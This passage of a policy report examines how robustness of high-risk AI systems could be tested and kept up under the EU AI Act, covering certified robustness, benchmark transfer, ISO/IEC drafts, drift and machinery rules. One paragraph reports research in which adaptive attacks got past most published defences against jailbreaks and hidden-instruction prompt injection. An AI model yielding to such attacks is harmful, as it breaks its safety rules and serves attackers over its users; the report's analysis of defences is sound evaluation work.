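where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With only two classes, such as "person" and "no person", p_B is at most 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p). For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

The method works because a slight change to the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so only a limited share of the votes can change. The formula gives the radius within which even the least favourable network would still return the same majority answer. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius without knowing more about the network than these probabilities.

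The tester has to estimate p from a sample. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the tester can be 95% confident that p is at least 0.997, which gives a radius of about 1.4 for the same σ. More noise can extend the radius, but it makes the picture harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues correctly classified and certified 49% of test pictures at a radius of 0.5, but only 12% at a radius of 3. The classifier's accuracy on unaltered pictures was 67% at the lower noise setting and 44% at the higher one.

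These radii are small compared with the changes a camera can meet in a factory or a football ground. A radius of 1 allows changes of 80 brightness steps out of 255 to ten pixels, or 8 steps to 1,000 pixels. Brightening every value in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels by a single step moves it a distance of about 1.5, well outside the 0.64 in the example. Rain, dirt on the lens or a new camera can change the picture far more than that. The detector may cope with all of them, but the guarantee is no evidence that it does. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) add in *Position* that guarantees of this kind are unlikely to cover an attacker who rotates or shifts the picture.

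They also point out that a certificate does not show that the answer is correct. A detector that answers "no person" to every picture gives the same answer however a picture is altered, so it would earn a certificate for every picture. A picture that someone has already tampered with can earn one too. At the stadium, if the printed spectacle frames made the system choose the wrong person's name by a wide enough margin, that name could be certified.

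Cullen and colleagues conclude that today's certificates may offer more "security theater" than security. That is a fair warning to anyone who relies on them in operation, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. The warning applies less in a laboratory, because testers can limit their count to pictures that the system both classifies correctly and certifies.

### Where certified methods stand

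Another line of research builds networks with a known limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. Dividing the winning answer's lead by that limit gives a radius within which the answer cannot change. This method requires no random sampling, but it has worked poorly on large, varied image datasets.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this approach up to networks with one to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, their best network for a radius of 1 classified 41.0% of unaltered pictures correctly and could certify 22.4%, about eight points more than earlier networks of this type. A second network, trained for a radius of about 0.14, classified 57.0% correctly and could certify 41.2%. The best ordinary classifiers get around 90% of ImageNet pictures right, without any guarantee.

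In 2019, randomised smoothing had already certified 37% at a radius of 1, although its guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Heavy computation has been one of its main drawbacks, since each certificate requires many runs of the network. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of this sampling with calculation and reports certification nearly ten times faster, with higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing.

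*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to a language model that looks for intruders in network traffic. The experiment took a vote over 20 noisy copies of each test item and used attacks developed against a different, simpler model. The system withstood these attacks more often than its certificates guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points. Part of the gap arises because the measured figure, unlike the certified one, leaves out items that the system got wrong before any attack. Attacks developed against another model are also fairly weak, so the result supports the certificates as a minimum but does not show that the system is 30 points safer than they guarantee.

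A committee could therefore write an exact pass mark today, such as 40% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. Two laboratories would probably agree on whether a classifier met it. But the committee would struggle to explain how that figure relates to the risk that a stadium turns away the wrong person or a vehicle hits someone.

### Three million hours without a failure

A manufacturer could run the person detector for a long time and count its mistakes instead of looking for a proof. It might want to show that the detector dangerously misses a person less than once in a million hours, the limit for performance level d in machinery.

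If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the manufacturer needs a test so long that a worse detector would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through it without a failure:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = 3.0 ÷ 10⁻⁶ = 3 million hours

That is about 340 years. A single dangerous failure during the test would raise the requirement to around 4.7 million hours. Level e would require about 3,400 years of testing even with no failures.

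A hundred detectors running in parallel could finish in under three and a half years, but only if their hours represent the conditions of use. A camera that watches an empty corridor all night adds hours but little evidence. A hundred cameras in the same warehouse also share the same lighting and workwear, so they are likely to fail in the same situations.

Testing on recorded pictures is faster but doesn't remove the problem. If the detector finds the person in all of 10,000 independent scenes, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 3 in 10,000. If one person steps in front of the vehicle every hour and every miss is dangerous, the failure rate could still be 300 times the permitted rate. To rule that out with the same confidence, the manufacturer would need 3 million independent scenes with no misses.

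Hardware reaches such figures because its makers can test it at a faster rate than normal use. On the power press, the valve takes almost 22 years to complete its 20 million operations, but a test rig that operates it once a second completes them in less than eight months. The ten-millionth operation puts much the same strain on the valve as the first, and valves of the same type wear in much the same way. Designers can then combine two monitored valves to achieve a lower failure rate than either has alone.

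A detector's misses are more like software mistakes, and showing it the same scene 20 million times would reveal nothing new. ISO 13849 doesn't give software mistakes an hourly failure rate, so it may be unreasonable to expect one for a neural network. But the press's light curtain detects a hand in a simple, known way, whereas nobody can list all the features a neural network uses to recognise a person.

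Field use offers a partial solution. A thousand vehicles, each working 4,000 hours a year, would collect 3 million hours in nine months. The detector could run in the background while a conventional laser scanner remains responsible for stopping the vehicle, and engineers could check every disagreement between the two. This is probably the best evidence a manufacturer could get, but it requires a large fleet before the detector is approved, and the detector must stay unchanged throughout.

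### Do benchmark scores carry over to the real world?

Most developers rely on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test data. A benchmark score would make a good pass mark if it predicted performance in use.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) tested existing image classifiers on new photographs, collected by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, although the new pictures were meant to be of the same kind. The classifiers that did best on the old pictures generally also did best on the new ones. The benchmark therefore ranked classifiers well but was a poor guide to how accurate each one was, which is what a pass mark depends on.

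Tests that use artificial disturbances have a worse record. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Some conditions were artificial, such as added noise or blur, and others used new photographs or video frames. Models that did better on the artificial conditions often did little or no better on the natural ones. Training on larger and more varied data helped in several cases but did not close the gap.

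Developers now train on much more data than they did in 2020, so current systems may well lose less accuracy on new photographs. But both studies compared one set of pictures with another, whereas a factory adds moving people, changing light and workers who react to the machine. Before using a blur test for the person detector, a committee would have to show that detectors with good blur scores also miss fewer people in fog. Without that evidence, it could repeat the mistake of the visibility test for earth-moving machinery, which gave consistent results even though drivers still missed people.

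### Do published defences survive stronger attacks?

Defences against deliberate attack have often looked good in the paper that introduced them and failed soon afterwards. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues re-examined 13 defences from leading conferences and got around all of them. Most of the original researchers had tried to attack their own defences, but not hard enough.

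Defences for language models have also failed under attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defences meant to stop people from talking a model out of its safety rules or steering it with instructions hidden in the text it reads. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rate was close to zero.

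Testing robustness is a serious problem for a standard. If the standard names a fixed set of attacks, any laboratory can repeat the test, but developers can prepare for those attacks and real attackers can use others. Requiring skilled people to look for new weaknesses brings the test much closer to the real risk, but the result then depends on who does the testing and how long they spend, since a team that finds nothing in a week might find a weakness in a month.

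A radius is also harder to define for text, because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while nearly every small change to a pixel leaves a picture's meaning intact. Testers therefore often use changes that should not affect the model's answer. The ISO/IEC draft describes tests that swap neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, or add a random web address to the end of a social media post, and then check whether the answer changes.

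Such tests suit a CV-screening system that sorts applications into a few groups. They are less useful for a model that writes free text, because two differently worded answers can be equally good, so someone first has to decide whether they mean the same thing. The international drafts on the Portail Qualité list include ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluating natural language processing systems, but its title refers to accuracy, not robustness.

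### What the international standards offer

The ISO/IEC 24029 series is the closest thing to an existing standard for AI robustness. It covers neural networks, the type of model behind most image and language systems. JTC 21 adopted Part 1, an overview from 2021, as a European technical report, CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1* (2023). It groups methods for assessing robustness into statistical, formal and empirical methods, the last of which include field trials. As a technical report, it gives background and sets no requirements.

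ISO/IEC published Part 2 in August 2023 (ISO/IEC, 2023). It covers formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs about what a network can do. The user describes the network mathematically, states a requirement and has a program check whether the network meets it. The requirement could be that the network still recognises a particular photograph of a car after a rotation of up to five degrees, so formal methods can cover some changes that a pixel radius leaves out. According to the draft (ISO/IEC, 2022), the outcome is a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

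But a proof about one photograph does not extend to the next. ISO/IEC describes broader guarantees for systems whose inputs each have a clear meaning, such as aircraft collision-avoidance systems. An engineer can state the range of valid values for those inputs, but nobody can do the same for "all pictures that contain a person". According to the draft, formal methods can also be difficult to scale up.

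Part 3, on statistical methods, was still a draft in December 2025. It is the most practical of the three parts for a system like the stadium camera. Under the draft, the company describes the conditions of use, lists the disturbances, chooses suitable data and justifies each choice in writing. It can then measure the drop in performance, the share of tests that fail, or the probability that the system breaks a stated requirement. The draft lists two further methods as suitable only for comparing networks, not for judging one on its own.

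For all three main measures, the company has to set the threshold before the assessment, taking account of the task, the context and good practice. If the system stays within the threshold, ISO/IEC treats it as robust in that respect. A company that has not set a threshold at the outset must do so during development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation", so it may already know how its system performs when it decides how good the system has to be. Engineers often have little choice with a new product, since they can't know in advance what is achievable. But a threshold set this way is a weak safeguard if the company is also the only one checking the result.

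The draft is even less specific about attacks. Its two-sentence clause on measuring resistance to them suggests counting the errors a system makes when its input is changed by up to a fixed amount, and names some ways to produce such changes. It does not set that amount or the number of errors allowed.

### Spain's guide to a missing standard

AESIA's *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), the Spanish guide to robustness, shows what guidance companies have until a harmonised standard is available. It came out of Spain's regulatory sandbox, a pilot scheme in which companies try out the AI Act's requirements with the authorities, and it draws heavily on the first two parts of ISO/IEC 24029.

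The guide sets out a cycle. A company chooses its robustness goals and metrics, plans and runs experiments, analyses and interprets the results, and decides whether the system is robust enough. If it isn't, the company changes the system, the experiments or the goals.

One worked example is a system that helps police identify false crime reports. The worst error would be to dismiss a true report as false. The company takes equal numbers of true and false reports, replaces 5% of the words at random with words from a general Spanish vocabulary, and checks how the system's answers change. Another company could easily repeat this test, but the example gives no limit on how many answers may change. The test replaces ten words in a 200-word report, and if one of them is "not", or the name of the stolen item, the system might be right to change its answer.

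The second example, a system for deciding promotions, is more useful in places. The company expects the system to lack information about some employees and possibly treat them unfairly, so the system alerts staff to the gaps. But AESIA suggests flagging everyone about whom the system has less information than average, which could easily be half the workforce. In this example too, the design team sets its own thresholds and repeats the process until it reaches "the desired robustness".

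The guide's technical annex is weaker. Many of the robustness metrics it lists, such as Cohen's kappa and the confusion matrix, are ordinary measures of how well a system classifies. They are informative about robustness only if the company calculates them both with and without a disturbance. A section on certifying robustness refers to ethical software licences, which restrict what people may do with a program but do not involve testing it.

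AESIA does not claim that its guide replaces the standard, and a small company that has never tested for robustness would learn a lot from the guide. But an inspector could use it to fail a system only if the company had skipped a step or missed a target it had set itself.

### Is a documented process enough?

Supporters of process standards have a good case for fixing the test methods and documentation in the standard and leaving any numbers to later standards for particular sectors. A single figure for every high-risk system would be arbitrary, since a tolerable error rate for sorting CVs could be disastrous for a vehicle. AESIA similarly calls robustness metrics "inseparable and dependent on the domain of application". Machinery standards also control software mistakes mostly through rules on how engineers work. A written record of the tests would at least give an inspector something specific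 to challenge.

Critics reply that complying with a standard without thresholds shows only that the company followed a process. If the Commission cited a standard like the ISO/IEC draft, a stadium supplier that accepts one false match per 1,000 visitors would have the same presumption of conformity as one that accepts one per 100,000. An authority that found the first system inadequate would have to prove it without a figure to rely on, as with the lawnmower.

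The Commission's criteria for reviewing standards do not clearly favour either side. A pure process standard regulates the company's conduct more than the product, and it leaves room for arbitrary choices because each company picks its own threshold. The Commission can accept process-based specifications for AI, but it objected to the lack of detail in earlier drafts.

A universal threshold would avoid both problems, but the criteria also require the test to be appropriate, and this one probably would not be. Any laboratory could check a clear rule such as "accuracy must not fall by more than five points under added noise", but the evidence on benchmarks gives little reason to think that a system that passes would also work in the rain.

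A cited standard ought to contain what the critics ask for, but supporters of process standards are right that nobody can yet supply it for AI in general. The most promising approach is therefore to set thresholds for narrow tasks, starting with accidental disturbances. The ISO/IEC draft gives an example of how to describe such a task. It specifies faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels, with typically more than 70% of the face visible, and gives the range of camera angles beyond which performance degrades. For stadium gates, a committee could add lighting levels, a common set of test pictures and a maximum rate of false matches and misses in each condition. It would need data from real gates to choose the lighting levels and error limits.

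The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that Commission officials said they would check all the requested AI standards for eligibility before public enquiry, ahead of the usual review for citation. The officials also blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. A committee would need more of that expertise to write a separate test for each task.

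A lasting pass mark for deliberate attacks seems out of reach for now. A standard could still specify the testers' skills, their access to the system and the minimum time they spend, and require the company to report what they found. This would partly be a process requirement, but buyers could at least compare systems tested with the same effort. The failure rate required of the person detector is too low to test, so a standard could require a second safeguard that works on a different principle, such as a laser scanner, and set the pass mark for that.

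## What happens when a system or its surroundings change after assessment?

A passing result applies to an AI system as it was on the day of the test, under the conditions the testers chose. The system may change later, and even an unchanged system can perform worse because the people around it or the places where it is used have changed.

### Four kinds of change

Some systems keep learning while in use, as the stadium's facial recognition system would if it added confirmed matches to its stored pictures.

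More often, someone retrains a system periodically. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes an HR department that retrains its CV-screening software on the latest twelve months of applications. The software still does the same job, but its performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. CERRE is a think tank, and companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or gave input to the series that includes this paper.

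A system can also change because its provider builds on somebody else's model. In another of CERRE's examples, the vendor of the CV-screening software replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, and the accuracy of the software's predictions changes significantly.

In the remaining case, the system stays fixed while its surroundings change. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of an upgrade to a new X-ray machine, which can change the format or look of the images a diagnostic system receives.

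There seems to be no public count of how often each of these changes happens in high-risk uses. Systems that keep learning in use are probably the rarest case, though they get most of the discussion and the AI Act has special rules for them. In a 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, noted that the AI devices it had authorised by then typically had locked models, which don't keep learning in use. A company that lets a hiring or credit system rewrite itself in use can't be sure that the system it vouches for still behaves as it did when it was assessed.

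Scheduled retraining is routine in areas such as credit scoring. Upstream changes are probably becoming more common, because more products rely on general-purpose models, whose developers eventually retire old versions. Changes in surroundings can affect any system that stays in use long enough, including those that also change in other ways.

### A crossing at dusk

Suppose a city has a camera at a pedestrian crossing that detects people who are still on the road and keeps the traffic waiting until they are across. AI safety components for managing road traffic are among the AI Act's listed high-risk uses. The detector misses 0.1% of people in daylight and 2% at dusk. At first, 5% of the people who use the crossing do so at dusk, so the overall miss rate is:

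0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.195%

Then a warehouse nearby adds an evening shift, and the share at dusk rises to 30%:

0.70 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 2% = 0.67%

The detector now misses more than three times as many people, although nobody has changed its code. If 10,000 people cross every day, the number it misses rises from about 20 to 67. Most of them will come to no harm because drivers usually see them, but the city bought the system to protect people whom drivers don't see.

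This is a mild form of drift. The detector is still worse at dusk than in daylight, but its rate in each condition hasn't changed, so anyone who knew both rates could have predicted the new figure from the warehouse's shift times. The city can't do this if the instructions for use give only the average.

Other changes are harder to predict. If electric scooters become popular and the provider never tested the detector on people riding them, nobody has a miss rate to use in the calculation. The right answer can also change. An employer that moves its shops online needs different skills, so a CV that deserved a high score three years ago may not deserve one today.

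### When does a change require a new assessment?

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. A change made after sale is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's technical requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Recital 128 in the Act's preamble gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example.

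Nothing at the crossing meets this definition, which requires a change to the AI system. The detector and its purpose are the same. If the provider's instructions had limited the detector to daylight, the city would be misusing it at dusk, because the stated conditions of use are part of the intended purpose. But if the instructions only describe a detector for pedestrian crossings, the miss rate could rise to the full 2% without triggering a new assessment.

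However, fixing the problem could trigger a new assessment. Retraining the detector on more pictures taken at dusk changes the system and may affect its compliance, even if for the better. Unless the provider planned for this change, it may have to assess the detector again. The provider of the crossing detector would repeat its self-assessment, while the maker of the stadium system would have to return to a notified body if it still had no cited standards to rely on. As CERRE points out, the Commission's handbook on product rules reduces the burden, because companies need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect.

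Small changes are often the hardest to classify. In one of CERRE's examples, an employer's HR department adjusts the scoring weights in a hiring system and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using the vendor's settings. The code and training data stay the same, but different people get interviews. If this counts as a substantial modification, the employer becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on a provider's duties.

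In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was developing guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE suggests that the guidelines list changes that do and do not count as substantial, as EU guidance on medical software already does, and set numerical thresholds where feasible.

In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses AI systems from several companies. One estimates each patient's risk before an operation. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and uses that estimate to set its alarm threshold, which is looser for low-risk patients so that nurses get fewer false alarms. The maker of the risk estimator then recalibrates it on data from newer patients, as planned, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people.

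The ward monitor now receives risk scores that mean something different from the ones its maker tested it with, so its performance may fall although nobody has changed the monitor itself. Like the detector at the crossing, it is affected by a change in its surroundings, but here the change happened because another company improved its product. Neither the monitor nor that product has necessarily undergone a substantial modification, even if the two together have become less safe.

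### Changes planned in advance

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. According to myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, changes to such a system and its performance are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Retraining and upstream changes can be exempt in much the same way, because the definition of a substantial modification excludes anything the provider foresaw or planned.

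Some such exception is necessary, since a system that learns every day would otherwise need a new assessment every day. But its effect depends on how precisely the provider has to describe the changes. One provider could write that it will retrain its CV-screening software every year on new applications. Another could add that it will test each new version on a fixed set of past cases and keep the old version if the error rate for any age group rises by more than one percentage point. Both providers have planned the change, but an inspector could object to a bad update much more easily under the second plan.

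CERRE notes that providers have a strategic choice about how broadly to define the scope of the first assessment. A broad definition is tempting because it leaves more room for later changes. CERRE responds that changes must stay within the limits set in the original risk assessment. This does constrain providers, but for most listed uses the provider, which has an interest in a broad definition, also carries out the assessment.

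The rule on feedback loops has a similar gap. The European Commission's *Article 15* applies it only to systems that continue to learn after sale, but *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that a fixed system can also influence the data it later receives. For example, once applicants discover that CV-screening software favours certain phrases, they all start using them, and the phrases no longer help to identify good candidates.

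Retraining can create another loop. If the vendor retrains the software on how well past recruits performed, the new training data leaves out the people the software rejected. It is unclear whether the rule covers this, because the preamble describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That sounds more like a system that changes by itself than one a vendor retrains every year.

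### Monitoring and incident reports

In the crossing example, the law relies on the provider to notice that something has changed. The European Commission's *Article 72* (official text as amended in July 2026) requires providers to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that they can evaluate whether it still complies. Where relevant, they must also analyse its interactions with other AI systems, which should help in cases like the hospital example. A provider that finds its system no longer complies must correct it, disable it or take it off the market.

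The Act therefore deals with the crossing, and Article 15 separately requires consistent performance throughout a system's life. But the provider has to compare the new miss rate with an "appropriate" level of robustness. No standard yet specifies that level, so the provider could accurately record the rise to 0.67% and still conclude that the detector complies.

The provider may also lack the data. Article 72 lets it use data from deployers, the organisations that use the system, and deployers must monitor the system according to the instructions for use. This monitoring doesn't help much with a problem that occurs at dusk if the instructions don't mention dusk. Police and other law-enforcement deployers do not have to supply sensitive operational data, which could limit what providers learn about some facial recognition systems.

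The Digital Omnibus also made the content of monitoring plans less uniform. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template by February 2026. The European Union replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for listed uses apply. It argued that the change would give providers more flexibility to fit monitoring to their organisation. Some flexibility is reasonable, because a crossing and a CV-screening system need different indicators. But a binding template would have made plans easier to compare, and an inspector can't fault a company merely for departing from a voluntary one.

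Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities. The European Commission's *Recital 155* lists these incidents as death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious damage to property or the environment. CEN/CLC JTC 21's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft of the quality management standard that the Commission later cited, gives deadlines of two days for incidents involving critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents.

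These reports would come too late to prevent the first accident at the crossing. The detector can miss 67 people a day without causing a serious incident, and the duty to report usually arises only once a car has hit someone. Even then, someone has to establish at least a plausible link between the accident and the AI system, whose log may contain no trace of a person it never detected. In hiring, an unfair rejection looks much like any other rejection, so the harm may become visible only when someone compares thousands of decisions.

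### Designs already on the market

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect will be exempt from these duties unless their design later changes significantly. According to the European Union, the exemption covers every unit of the same type and model. A vendor that lawfully sells one copy of its CV-screening software to a private employer in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so the city's detector could be exempt for up to two years and eight months.

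Product laws often let manufacturers continue selling existing designs for a while. But an exemption that lasts as long as the design stays the same makes more sense for a lawnmower than for a system that can get worse without changing. It also gives vendors a reason to leave a deteriorating system alone, because redesigning the software to restore its accuracy could end the exemption. Minor corrections should not end it, but cautious lawyers may still advise against retraining until the Commission explains what counts as a significant change.

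### How much do systems drift in practice?

One of the best-documented cases is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, sold by Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked its scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 7% of the stays. The model missed two-thirds of these cases at the alert threshold the researchers used, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

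That study found a gap between Epic's results and one hospital's, not a decline over time. The pandemic provided clearer evidence of what happens when a system's surroundings change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) found that alerts rose by 43% around the start of the pandemic, while the number of patients fell by 35%. Alerts per patient therefore more than doubled. Many COVID-19 patients were gravely ill, so not all the extra alerts were false, but the University of Michigan's hospital turned the alerts off because too many were false.

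Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. This should help with differences between hospitals. But two hospitals with the same product may then have models that behave differently, so a test at one is weaker evidence about the other.

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, Subasri and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020 to study a model that predicts deaths in hospital. They found harmful data shifts linked to patients' demographics, the type of hospital and the pandemic. Retraining the model when a drift alarm went off improved its performance during the pandemic. The study supports the method, but because it used past records, it doesn't show how the method would perform in a busy hospital.

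A change in the data does not always make a system worse. In *Empirical Data Drift Detection Experiments on Real-World Medical Imaging Data* (2024), Kore and colleagues studied chest X-rays from before and after COVID-19 arrived and found that monitoring a model's performance was a poor way to detect changes in the images. A hospital that monitors only accuracy may therefore miss an early warning, but monitoring only the data may set off alarms about harmless changes.

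Most of this evidence comes from medicine, where hospitals keep detailed records that researchers can often access. Much less is public about hiring, credit scoring or facial recognition. Systems in those fields may be more stable, but it is at least as likely that few outsiders have been able to check them.

### What could a standard require?

A standard could require the provider to declare performance separately for each important condition, so the city would receive 0.1% and 2% instead of an average. The system could then record the share of people who cross at dusk and use it to estimate the overall miss rate. If the provider had set a limit of 0.4% in advance, the alarm would go off once about 16% of people crossed at dusk. This takes very little work, because nobody has to check whether the detector was right.

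But it works only while the two rates remain correct. To verify them, someone has to watch recordings and count the people the detector missed. A reviewer who checked 1,000 randomly chosen people a month would expect about two misses before the warehouse added its shift and about seven afterwards. If five or more misses triggered an alarm, the reviewer would get a false alarm in about one month in 20 and would catch the change in its first month about four times out of five. A lower threshold would catch it more often but cause more false alarms.

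A standard could specify how many people to check and how reliable the alarm must be, even if it left the acceptable miss rate to a later standard for pedestrian crossings.

A standard could require a provider that retrains its system to test each new version in every declared condition and reject it if performance fell too far in any of them. The provider should compare each new version with the one originally assessed as well as the latest one. Otherwise, ten updates could each lower performance by a tenth of a percentage point and pass, even though together they lowered it by a full point.

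The provider could also keep the previous version ready in case an update goes wrong. Rolling back helps after a bad retraining or an upstream change, provided the old upstream model is still available. It would not help at the crossing, because the previous version would have the same trouble at dusk.

The 2025 draft from CEN/CLC JTC 21, which may differ from the final edition, requires providers to plan and document their monitoring. Their procedures must define, where applicable, what counts as a breach of their quality objectives, including shifts in performance over time, but providers choose the numerical thresholds themselves.

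The draft is less strict about changes planned in advance. The technical documentation "can include" numerical limits for test results, a step-by-step procedure and an assessment of the planned changes' cumulative effect. The draft defines "can" as expressing a possibility, so a provider could apparently follow this clause without setting any limits. The clauses on changes and monitoring do not mention rollback.

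Even under a stricter standard, labels (records of the right answers) would often be late or missing. A bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays a loan, and it never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. In medicine, a successful alert can make the label misleading. If a doctor responds to a sepsis alert by giving antibiotics in time, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the alert will then look like a false alarm in the records.

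The provider may also be unable to see the data, for example because an employer has good privacy reasons not to share applicants' CVs. Under the draft, a provider that can't monitor a system directly must put appropriate monitoring requirements in the instructions for use where this is necessary to reduce risk. This is sensible, but an employer with 50 applicants a year has too few cases to detect much, however good the instructions are. The provider might get better evidence by collecting monthly totals from hundreds of employers, without receiving any CVs.

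A provider that builds on another company's model needs a contract that covers changes to the model, as well as tests. The AI Act, as amended, requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. A provider could use this rule to demand notice before a supplier changes its model, though a small provider may have little bargaining power against a large AI company. The rule does not apply to suppliers of free and open-source tools and components, other than general-purpose models.

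### How does the US approve changes in advance?

In December 2022 the US Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, a plan should include a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their impact. The CEN/CLC JTC 21 draft has much the same structure, so the committee may well have borrowed it.

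The main difference is that the FDA reviews the plan before the manufacturer can rely on it. Its guidance also recommends that a plan cover a limited number of specific, testable changes. In the EU, a notified body may examine planned changes to a facial recognition system or a medical device, but a vendor of CV-screening software approves its own plan. Almost identical plans could therefore offer very different levels of protection in the US and the EU.

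Little is known about how well the American plans work. Only a small minority of the AI devices authorised so far appear to have one. A manufacturer that follows its plan does not need a new authorisation, so the public record typically shows that the FDA approved the plan, but not how often the manufacturer used it or whether any new version failed its tests. Regular public reports on updates would provide much of this information, and the EU could ask for them from the start.

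A change control plan also covers only changes the manufacturer makes to the device, so it would not help when a hospital starts treating different patients. The FDA has recognised this problem, and in September 2025 it asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift.

### Don't machines change too?

Defenders of the New Approach can fairly reply that ordinary products also change. Valves wear out and owners modify their machines. EU product law already had the concept of substantial modification, which the AI Act borrowed. The surroundings of ordinary products change too. Many machinery standards set distances using old measurements of people's hands and arms, which may no longer fit the people who use the machines. On this view, AI differs from machinery only in degree, and maintenance, inspection and the existing rules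 on modifications can deal with changes to AI systems and their surroundings.

The difference is one of degree, as they say, but it is large. A press's owner can replace a worn valve on schedule, but the detector's provider can't plan for a new shift at a warehouse it doesn't know about. Measuring a press's stopping time takes an inspector minutes. The reviewer at the crossing has to check 1,000 people and still has a one-in-five chance of missing the change in the first month. Presses also wear separately, while a change to a general-purpose model can alter every product built on it on the same day.

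In some respects AI systems are easier to maintain than machines. They can record the conditions they work in, and a provider can send a correction to all its customers overnight. A manufacturer that finds a fault in an industrial press may have to send out engineers. These advantages depend on someone monitoring the system and having the authority to act on the results.

Machinery law already requires an outside assessor for some self-learning safety components, but that requirement would not cover a detector that stays the same while its surroundings change. A standard could address this by requiring the provider to repeat the relevant tests at fixed intervals, and sooner if a monitored condition left its declared range, even if nobody had changed the system. At the crossing, the provider would have to retest the detector once the number of people crossing at dusk exceeded the declared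 range.

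## Why does machinery law require outside assessment of self-learning safety functions?

From 20 January 2027, anyone who sells a self-learning safety component for machinery in the EU will need a notified body to assess it, even if the component follows every relevant harmonised standard. Makers of most other high-risk AI systems can assess their own products. Lawmakers wrote this rule into the 2023 Machinery Regulation, before they finished the AI Act, and kept it in July 2026 when they changed how the AI Act applies to machinery.

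### Which products need a notified body?

Annex I to *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* puts riskier products into two groups. The second, Part B, includes metal presses, circular saws and devices that detect people. Makers can assess these products themselves if they follow harmonised standards or common specifications that are specific to the category and cover all the relevant requirements.

Part A has no such option. Four of its six entries are mechanical products, such as vehicle lifts. The fifth covers safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving". The sixth covers machines with a built-in system of this kind that is not sold separately. For these machines, the notified body assesses only that system.

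Article 25 gives the manufacturer a choice of three procedures. In the first, a notified body examines the design and the manufacturer then checks its own production. In the second, the notified body approves and audits the manufacturer's whole quality system, which is roughly the kind of check under which the breast-implant maker PIP deceived its notified body for years. In the third, the notified body examines each finished unit, which makes sense mainly for one-off machines.

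A company that buys a certified component does not need a second certificate just because it installs the component in a machine, which saves a lot of repeated work. But a camera that detects people well from one vehicle may do worse on a taller one, and the vehicle's maker has to assess that risk itself.

### Why did lawmakers single out machine learning?

Under Article 6, a product category belongs in Part A if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one of four conditions. Machine learning fits two of them well, the lack of harmonised standards and the uncertainty in existing methods of risk assessment for a new technology. The other two concern repeated accidents and repeated misuse of standards, and learned safety functions are too new to have much of a record on either.

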